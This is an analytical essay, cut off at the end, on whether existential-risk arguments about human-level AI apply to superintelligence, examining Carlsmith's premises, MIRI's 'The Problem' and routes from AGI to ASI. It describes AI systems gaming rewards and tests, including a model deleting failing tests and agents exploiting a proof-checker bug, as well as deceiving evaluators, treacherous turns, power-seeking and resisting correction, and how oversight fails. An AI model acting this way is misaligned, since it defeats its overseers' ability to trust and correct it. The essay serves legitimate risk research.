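# Do arguments for the risk of human-level AI carry over to superintelligence?

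## What separates human-level AI from superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds people in virtually all domains and, on stricter definitions, large expert organisations as well. Both appear in arguments that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The arguments differ in detail but tend to share an outline: developers build very capable systems; some turn out to be misaligned, with goals or behaviour that nobody intended or would want; the misaligned systems gain power at people's expense; and humanity ends up disempowered, with no lasting control over its future.

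Some authors who argue that AI poses a risk have a roughly human-level system in mind, while others mean one far more capable than any person or institution. People often conflate the two in discussion. A premise can be plausible about one and doubtful about the other, so it helps to know how far apart they are, which depends a good deal on whose definitions one uses.

### Where the definitions put the line

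Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology to describe systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Their paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a system on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a much higher standard, comparing AGI to the ten most competent people the reader knows of, combined into one tireless worker. An argument about AGI in that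 last sense is already partly an argument about superintelligence.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on two dimensions, performance and generality. A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, and it may be well above the threshold on some.

| Level of a general system | Minimum performance on most cognitive tasks |
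|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent AGI | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert AGI | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional AGI | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| ASI | better than every human |

A system is compared only with people who have the skill in question, so its English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate English speakers. "Competent" is therefore a higher standard than "as good as the median person", though people often treat the two as the same. Morris and colleagues expected most harm from systems below Expert to come from how people use them, and they placed many of the existential concerns at Exceptional and above. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose criticism appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), objected that the scheme has only two grades of generality, narrow and general, and proposed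 five.

Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) required an intellect far above the cleverest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which did the most to popularize the term, similarly defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Morris and colleagues require less in one respect, since a system that only slightly outperforms every individual would qualify, even though it might do worse than a good research institute.

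*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms. An AGI is a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must do so in a tenth of the time or less. That means doing hundreds of thousands of expert-years of work in a year or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with better tools a large enough group could meet any challenge by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. These definitions leave a wide range between AGI, which is comparable to an ordinary adult, and ASI, which is more productive than an entire scientific field. A system at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall within that range.

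### A single scale

Rough definitions are enough for Genewein and colleagues because they treat AGI and ASI as regions on one continuous scale. The scale comes from Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed that definition as a formula.

The set-up is a loop. An agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, over and over, with total reward never above 1. An environment can be a coin-guessing game, chess, or anything else that a computer could in principle simulate. The agent's score is its expected total reward in each environment, added up over all of them, with simpler environments counting for more:

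$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, since an agent does well by betting on the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen.

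Legg and Hutter gave examples of how different agents would score. An agent that acts at random scores close to the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also does very badly, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would beat it. Longer memory and foresight both raise the score. In one of their toy environments, the agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward or climb for none, but sliding down then gives sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs, because it has to look two steps ahead to see the larger reward.

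By construction, no agent can score higher on this scale than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more credence, revises those credences with each observation, and always picks the action with the highest expected reward over the long run. No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can compute $K$ in general, but some algorithms approach AIXI from below as they get more computing power.

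If this picture is right, nothing special happens at the human level. A premise like "the more capable the system, the more it does X" would apply more strongly to superintelligence than to human-level AI. Anyone using a premise that depends on a threshold has to explain what changes there, and "it becomes smarter than us" may or may not be enough of an explanation.

This picture has weak points, though. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the score depends on which reference computer one uses to measure program length, and concluded that it is "entirely subjective". Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on their own scale. Because much of the human brain specialises in handling input from human sense organs, they allowed that a person might not score far above some learning algorithms. An older objection, to the idea of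 a scale itself, comes from Müller (2020), who complains in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity without discussing it at any length. A formula that outputs a single number does not answer that complaint, because two agents with equal scores can fail at different things. Genewein and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say they do not use the score literally and that the abilities of actual systems may be jagged. The continuum is a reason to distrust sharp lines, but measurements are best sought elsewhere.

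### What digital minds gain from more computing power

Some differences between people and machines have little to do with cleverness. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow with faster or more plentiful computers:

- **Input and output speed.** A current language model can take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed.** More computing power lets a system run one line of thought faster, or many side by side.
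- **Memory.** Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's models already memorise large parts of the internet.
- **Independence from hardware.** A system can move to a better computer, possibly while it is running.
- **Exact copying.** Operators can duplicate the code together with everything the system has learned, then start, halt and restore copies as they need them.
- **Shared experience.** Copies can pool what each has learned. If they are alike enough, they can exchange the raw learning signal itself.

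According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, Bostrom says electronic components run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Brains, however, may be more energy-efficient, as analogue computation can be in principle. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues relay, thinks that people form deep abstractions precisely because they can communicate so little so slowly. A machine with much higher bandwidth may never need to form such abstractions.

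AGI has all six advantages as much as ASI does, so the phrase "human-level AI" is slightly misleading. It describes how well one instance does a task, but a company that owns one median-level system can run a million copies of it day and night, all with the same training and memories. Genewein and colleagues count such a collective as a single ASI if it performs well enough. Whether adding copies would be enough to reach that level depends on how well they can work together.

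### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of anything that exists now. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a *quality superintelligence* as "at least as fast as the typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent"; the usual analogy is the difference between people and other animals. Including the collective kind was a change of mind, or at least of emphasis, for Bostrom. In 1998 he had ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences, arguing that they are not intellects and that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

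Each kind of superintelligence suits different tasks. The reading-group summary gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel find it only slightly sooner than one would. Bostrom calls the tasks a system can already do its direct reach. He thinks the three kinds have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others. That may be true in the long run, but it is little help in understanding the period before then.

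The distinction between speed, quality and collective superintelligence matters for the risk argument. For example, each type makes human oversight difficult in a different way. If a person has to approve each step, a speed superintelligence produces too many steps to review, though a person could still follow any single step given an afternoon. Extra time would not help a person follow the steps of a quality superintelligence. With a collective superintelligence, supervisors might understand every member and still miss what the whole is doing. Arguments about what a superintelligent agent would want also apply poorly to a collective unless its members share goals. Bostrom suggests that copies of one system could share goals, which is plausible for exact duplicates but less so once the copies have had different experiences.

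### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

AI has already surpassed human experts in parts of mathematics. In the revised version of their June 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch, many in a form a computer can check. In Bostrom's terms, the volume of manuscripts looks like speed or collective superintelligence within one domain, and the fluid-flow proof perhaps like some quality superintelligence. Outside mathematics, AI systems translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let a user gain extra privileges,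 with draft patches.

In other areas, AI systems' abilities are uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several systems on eight dimensions and finds a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses in all of them. Language, social cognition and memory for facts are among the strongest, while planning, instrumental reasoning (working out means to an end) and object permanence (understanding that things persist when out of sight) are among the weakest. The best performers were two Gemini 3 models, now a generation old, so ability levels have probably changed more than the pattern has. Genewein and colleagues name continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as current weaknesses, and judge today's models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter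 Norvig, by contrast, argued in 2023 that the language models of that year already qualified as AGI. Better tests might settle some of this disagreement. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition.

The first system to match a typical person at everything will likely be far ahead of people at many things. An AI with evenly human-level abilities, which many arguments implicitly assume, will probably never exist. The order in which an AI gains abilities may therefore matter more for risk than its average level of ability. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

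### Which arguments came first

Arguments about AI risk largely began with superintelligence, rather than being extended to it from human-level AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the passage, which Müller quotes, Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the idea in the 2000s, typically imagining a single "seed AI" that rewrites itself. Bostrom's book on superintelligence followed in 2014.

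Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* traces how the arguments were later recast for less extreme systems. On his reading, Bostrom's case for a likely catastrophe relies on a sudden jump in ability. The jump would let one system gain a decisive lead over everyone else, rule out learning by trial and error, and make a "treacherous turn" likely, in which a system behaves well while weak and stops once it is strong. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace did not rely on a jump. They argued that AI systems could spread through the economy gradually and that, if nobody had solved alignment by then, human values would slowly cease to shape what happens. Adamczewski adds that they made this case in less detail and left open whether the result would count as an existential catastrophe. A commenter on the essay noted that a decisive lead depends on the gap between the most capable system and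 the next most capable, while the gradual story depends on the gap between AI systems and people.

Later versions of the argument require even less ability. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) requires a system that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world. Carlsmith explicitly says that this need not amount to AGI, let alone superintelligence, but he also requires that the system make and act on plans and understand its strategic situation.

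The question of carryover therefore applies in both directions. Good's argument is hard to apply to human-level AI because it depends on a machine that is better than every human engineer at designing machines, and a median-level system is not. Carlsmith's argument extends easily to superintelligence as far as ability goes, since an ASI would far exceed the level of ability it requires. But greater ability alone does not settle whether an ASI would also plan in pursuit of its own goals.

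## The premises of the risk argument and how they could carry over

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets out a route to catastrophe before 2070 in six premises and gives a probability for each. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds short labels, with which the premises run roughly as follows:

1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant ways.
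2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
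6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. For example, the probability for alignment difficulty is estimated given that such systems are feasible and in demand. A system counts as safe enough if it would seek power only in circumstances that it never encounters in use.

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because it makes a failure hard to contain. Radioactive contamination is also hard to clean up, but a capable system with a plan of its own might work against the people trying to contain it.

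### Which systems the argument is about

Carlsmith has in mind systems that meet three conditions, and calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can qualify if they come close to fully automating such a task.

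*Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo does this, but a thermostat does not. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model an agentic planner, because the model is not choosing the plan to promote an objective of its own.

A system has *strategic awareness* if its model of the world includes the effects of gaining and keeping power. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

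A system can meet all three conditions and still be worse than a schoolchild at many things. Carlsmith deliberately made the conditions easy to meet. He wanted conditions that a system must meet to be dangerous, and he accepts that some APS systems would not be a threat, even in large numbers. He expects much of his discussion to apply to stronger systems too. But the argument would not cover an ASI that did no planning or had no model of its own strategic position, however capable it was.

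There are at least three ways to carry an argument like this up to superintelligence, and they rely on different assumptions.

### If a weaker system is dangerous, a stronger one is more so

The simplest way to carry the argument over is to say that whatever makes a human-level system dangerous will make a superintelligent one more dangerous. This requires every premise to hold at least as well for superintelligence. If one premise weakens, the others have to strengthen enough to make up for it, and the argument then depends on how much each premise changes. For example, speed is dangerous in both cars and airliners, but airliners are much faster than cars and still much safer per mile.

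The fullest argument of this kind is *The Problem*, published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and written mostly by Rob Bensinger. It is about ASI, but in many of its steps MIRI starts with something visible in weaker systems and considers how greater ability would affect it. For example, the chess program Stockfish replans around every obstacle and never goes easy on an opponent. MIRI expects the same behavior from any system that can finish long, complicated tasks in an unpredictable world, because such tasks require it.

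If the system has the wrong goal, people who interfere become obstacles to it. That may be only a nuisance while the system is less intelligent than they are, but MIRI thinks it becomes "an enormous problem" once the system is smarter. Other problems also get worse as systems become more capable. Current models deceive their evaluators clumsily, and better ones will probably do it well. Training on human ratings already encourages flattery, and it stops working when the raters can no longer understand what a system proposes. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon.

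MIRI's argument also requires the strong system to follow soon after the weak one. Its main historical example is Go. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, surpassed every human player after three days of training. MIRI concludes from cases like these that once AI can do something at all, it very soon does it far better than any human.

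A commenter on *The Problem* objected that this is false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and coding, and even of Go, unless "playing Go at all" means beating professionals. Another commenter wrote that Go programs could play "at all" by about 2009, eight years before AlphaGo Zero, and that chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s but took about forty years to become seriously superhuman. The second commenter did defend a narrower claim, that a program can go from useless to preferable almost overnight when a task has a fixed standard, such as recognising dogs in photographs with few enough errors, because the program is also cheaper and never gets tired.

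The dates support the objection. A gap of several years would be a real problem for the "more so" argument, because human-level AI would change the conditions in which superintelligence arrives. One commenter on *The Problem* listed what people could do during such a gap. They would have had a clear warning, and they could study misalignment in systems they could still control, use those systems for alignment research, and give them jobs that nobody would trust to an ASI. Another commenter estimated that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. None of this implies that ability stops at the human level, and the commenters did not claim that it does.

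A different criticism concerns MIRI's remark that most of the goals an ASI could have would be very bad for people. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* compares this reasoning to arguing that a stranger probably has more than a million children, because the number must fit in a 32-bit integer and almost all such integers exceed a million. That argument ignores everything else we know about people. Likewise, we know that developers choose the training data and the feedback, so the goals of a trained system are not a random draw from all possible goals.

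MIRI has a separate argument that training will miss its target. Natural selection rewarded reproduction but produced creatures that like junk food. MIRI's case has to rest mostly on this argument, and counting the possible bad goals adds little to it.

### Projecting from current systems

Another way is to track how the failures of existing systems change as the systems improve, and extend the trend. This assumes that nothing changes in kind along the way.

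The philosopher Leonard Dung argued this way in 2023, starting from two cases. One was ChatGPT, which confidently stated falsehoods, such as that 47 is larger than 64, and could be prompted into giving offensive or dangerous answers, although OpenAI had trained it not to. The other was an OpenAI program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers rewarded it for points, expecting it to race. It found a spot where it could circle indefinitely, hitting targets and crashing into another boat, and scored more than it could have by racing.

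Dung first had to show that these were failures of alignment and not of ability. Finishing the race is easier than finding the loop, so a weaker program might have missed the loop and raced as intended. In this case, more ability made behaviour worse. With language models, slightly rewording a request often produced the right answer, so the model was already able to give it.

Dung concluded from the two cases that misalignment is hard to predict, sometimes hard to detect, and hard to fix. Dung also concluded that it does not depend on one training method, that it makes systems less useful, and that some degree of it is the normal result of machine learning.

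These lessons have mixed implications for stronger systems. Detection should become harder, since people will struggle to tell whether a system that is better than them at science is doing science or making it up. A more capable system should also find more ways to earn reward without doing what its designers wanted. But developers have less reason to deploy a badly misaligned system if it is less useful, and a more capable model may learn more reliably from human feedback. Dung thinks the net effect is worrying. But he uses "AGI" to mean a system that exceeds people in some strategically important fields, which is a higher bar than typical human ability.

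Developments since 2023 fit this mixed picture. The best systems now prove hard theorems and don't make mistakes with 47 and 64. But systems still game their rewards, as the one in the boat race did. In 2025, one participant in the discussion of *The Problem* complained that Anthropic's model Sonnet was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code. Two kinds of failure are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that each kind needs its own projection.

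The gravest risks Dung describes are that a sufficiently capable system might resist correction or make a treacherous turn. Neither the 2023 ChatGPT nor the boat did anything like that, and Dung argues for these risks from instrumental convergence rather than from a trend. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. The argument may be right, but it is theoretical and concerns a change in kind, while projecting from a trend assumes that no such change occurs.

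A commenter on *The Problem* illustrated the same difficulty with a dragon. Someone who raises a dragon in a city can learn a lot from it while it is small, but those lessons have to hold the first time it is able to burn the city down, whether it grew up in a day or a decade. Another commenter replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A pessimist therefore has to name the feature of the new setting that would cause failure, since newness alone is not a reason to expect it. The best candidate is probably the opportunity to misbehave successfully, because a system that behaves well only while misbehaviour would fail gives no sign of this beforehand.

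### Human-level AI as the builder of superintelligence

One can also argue that human-level AI is dangerous because of what it would lead to. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this argument from the one about power-seeking and call it the Singularity Hypothesis. On this hypothesis, human-level AI leads to rapid further progress and eventually to systems far more capable than any human. This assumes that AI systems can do the research that improves AI, that the improvements continue, and that nobody stops the process.

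The hypothesis that AGI would lead to ASI doesn't require the AGI to be dangerous itself, since even a perfectly obedient AGI could help its owners build an ASI that nobody can control. But the hypothesis predicts only that ASI will exist, not what goals it will have, so it mainly supports the possibility premise, and the other premises need separate support. MIRI's *The Problem* combines its "more so" argument with a version of this hypothesis, that systems of human-level generality would probably soon produce ASI.

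Bales and colleagues also describe how AI systems could gain power without being smarter than people. Many copies might gain it by cooperating, through numbers alone. People might also hand power over, for instance by letting AI control military drones. So some of the risk from human-level AI would remain even if the Singularity Hypothesis were false.

### Carlsmith's numbers at a higher level of ability

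In 2021 Carlsmith gave the six premises 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplied together:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

That is a risk of about 5% by 2070. The two 40% estimates, for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, lower it the most. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many alignment problems before deployment. He also saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the end of human control.

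Carlsmith called the result unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% with low and high guesses for each premise. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* uses the same estimate, according to an EA Forum *Summary*. His 65% for the possibility premise probably looks low after the progress of 2026. Replacing it with 100% and keeping the other premises' figures gives a total of 8%.

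Moving from APS systems to ASI could change almost every factor.

*Possibility* is either less likely to hold for ASI than for APS systems or equally likely. Any ASI that plans and is strategically aware is also an APS system, so ASI cannot be more likely than APS systems by a given date. A "more so" argument therefore has to be about how dangerous ASI would be if it were built.

The *incentives* to build a superintelligence could be stronger than those to build human-level AI, because it would be worth more. They could be weaker if human-level systems already did most of the profitable work, or if the danger had become obvious.

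*Alignment difficulty* is the most contested premise. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* treats it as an open question whether alignment becomes harder or easier with superhuman systems. It cites an informal 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, in which some put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5% and others above 95%.

*Power-seeking* could increase if more capable systems saw more ways to benefit from power. Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments establish this premise at any level of capability. Müller and his co-author Michael Cannon think that "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the risk argument.

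*Disempowerment* is the premise with the strongest case for being more likely with superintelligence than with human-level AI. One reason is that people hold each other in check partly by deterrence, which works between parties of comparable strength. The reply to critics of *AI Survival Stories* makes this point and expresses doubt that humanity could deter an AI vastly more powerful than itself.

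The probability of *Catastrophe* is already 95%, so it can't rise much. It could fall if superintelligent systems tended to have good values, though Carlsmith was sceptical of that.

The last two columns below show how such changes could affect the total, using figures invented for illustration. Illustration A assumes that AI's abilities grow faster than people's ability to control it. Illustration B assumes that years of human-level AI give people better tools and more reason for caution. Both assume that an ASI which had already done great damage would very probably go on to take over.

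| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 (APS systems) | Illustration A (ASI) | Illustration B (ASI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 70% | 25% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 15.3% | 2.1% |
| All six, if the systems are feasible | 7.9% | 38.3% | 5.3% |

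Under Illustration A, the risk given that the systems are feasible is almost five times Carlsmith's. Under Illustration B, it is about a third lower than his, even though the figure for disempowerment is more than double his. Someone could therefore be certain that a hostile ASI would win and still think ASI less risky than Carlsmith thought APS systems were. Carlsmith expected the numbers to go up assuming that sufficiently advanced systems would be built.

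### Why multiplying premises is disputed

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes the earlier premises are true. Thorstad states the premises without that condition, so multiplying their probabilities would be valid only if the premises were independent. The disagreement is over whether people can estimate these conditional probabilities reliably, and whether the list of premises distorts the answer.

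Carlsmith warns that people judging a later premise may fail to properly imagine that the earlier ones have come true. For example, suppose someone thinks illustrations A and B are equally likely to describe the real world. Averaging the two total risks gives 8.7%, but averaging the figures for each premise first and then multiplying gives only 6.9%. The second method is wrong because the truth of one premise is evidence about the others. Strong incentives are more likely under A, so someone who learns that incentives are strong should think A more likely and raise their figure for alignment difficulty from 47.5% to about 53%.

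Adding premises can also bias the overall probability downward, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy".

The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without strong incentives, or a system that falls short of the APS conditions might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two to it.

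In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defends splitting the argument into premises because leaving a claim whole can make it hard to see how many things must go a particular way for it to be true. He also tried shorter versions. One with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, gave 4.6%, close to his original estimate, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. This is some evidence that the result is not peculiar to Carlsmith, but it doesn't show that the list of premises is neutral, since both used the same list.

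*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the list of premises itself, because the list is about how a catastrophe might come about, and it may be better to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares of MIRI similarly objects that the risk may be more naturally seen as many separate ways to fail than as one chain of events that must all occur. The difference could be large for superintelligence, because several developers might build successive versions of it over a long period. A 2% risk in each of ten decades adds up to about 18% over the century.

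## Whether human-level AI would lead to superintelligence

The usual reason for expecting superintelligence is that human-level AI would help build it. This argument dates back to 1965 and long relied mostly on intuitions about how intelligent machines could help one another, but economists and AI researchers have recently tried to measure the quantities it depends on.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

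The intelligence explosion in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) requires each machine to design a better one. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left this repetition implicit. Good also did not address how AI would get from human level to ultraintelligence.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied that step in *The Singularity*. He used "AI" to mean human-level AI, "AI+" to mean AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" to mean AI at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. Chalmers argued that there will be AI, that AI would lead to AI+, and that AI+ would lead to AI++, unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban. He allowed that AI might take centuries to arrive and that each later step might take decades.

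Chalmers's argument that AI would lead to AI+ assumes that people can extend the method that produced AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obvious how to extend that method to produce much greater intelligence. Software looks easier to extend, because developers can add computing power or improve the algorithms.

Chalmers argues that AI+ would lead to AI++ because each generation of systems could design a more intelligent one. This argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, assuming intelligence can be meaningfully measured this way. After fifty generations, the systems are 117 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If the gains instead halve each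 time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point, far short of AI++.

Chalmers thought denying proportionality was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he was mildly disappointed that none of his many commentators had focused on it.

### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Having AI systems design their successors is only one way to reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, which could all operate at once.

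One way to get from human-level AI to superintelligence is to keep scaling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, investment grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but nobody knows how much more capable this would make AI. More computing power lets a system search through more possibilities, but brute-force search fails even in chess, where strong programs depend on selecting which moves to explore.

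A new paradigm might also be enough to produce superintelligence, and the current one probably needs some change. Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that today's approach, which trains a large network on human data, tunes it and then freezes it, will not reach even AGI without additions such as continual learning. Many researchers are working on those additions. A more radical change, such as a new architecture, is nearly impossible to forecast.

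The third route, through large collectives of AI agents, needs the least new technology. If individual systems stalled near human level, developers could still run enormous numbers of them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on runs of up to eight hours in one test of AI research ability.

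Twenty million copies of one researcher may be less useful than they sound. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Copies can work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether giving them different instructions would make them different enough to get the second benefit.

The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. It can write better code, design better chips or produce better training data for the next generation. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games. Groups of systems could also specialise, which would free resources for more systems and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food.

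### What could stall progress

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by training models on their own successful attempts at problems. But in fields such as biology, checking an attempt may take a slow and expensive experiment. Money, chips and electricity could also run short, although higher revenue from AI can pay for more chips and electricity.

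Another problem is telling whether a system has improved. Systems under strong pressure to pass an imperfect test tend to find its flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which an agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick, though some of them protested and tried to alert the organisers. Recursive improvement that rewarded such tricks would produce systems that were better at passing tests but not at research.

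Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a deeper obstacle, the "abstraction barrier". Current systems learn mostly from human products, which are already divided into human concepts. A modern model trained on just as much text, but only on pre-Newtonian science, would probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If Lerchner is right, AI can recombine human concepts with superhuman speed and memory but cannot form fundamentally new ones. A system that could form them would still have to test them against the physical world, and could do so only as fast as experiments can be run.

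The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can go beyond what people already know. They are weaker evidence that it can form new concepts, because the best-known results answer questions mathematicians had already posed. Even if the barrier exists, it might apply only to individual systems, and a large enough collective of them could still be more capable than human organisations.

The best-documented reason progress might slow is that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling in the density of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a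 year. This reply is incomplete, because a workforce that does decades of research in a year also uses up decades' worth of easy ideas. Whether progress slows depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the research gets harder.

### A model of the feedback

A simple model can answer that question. Let $I$ be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let $A$ be the quality of that software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of hardware. Suppose that

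$$A = I^{r}$$

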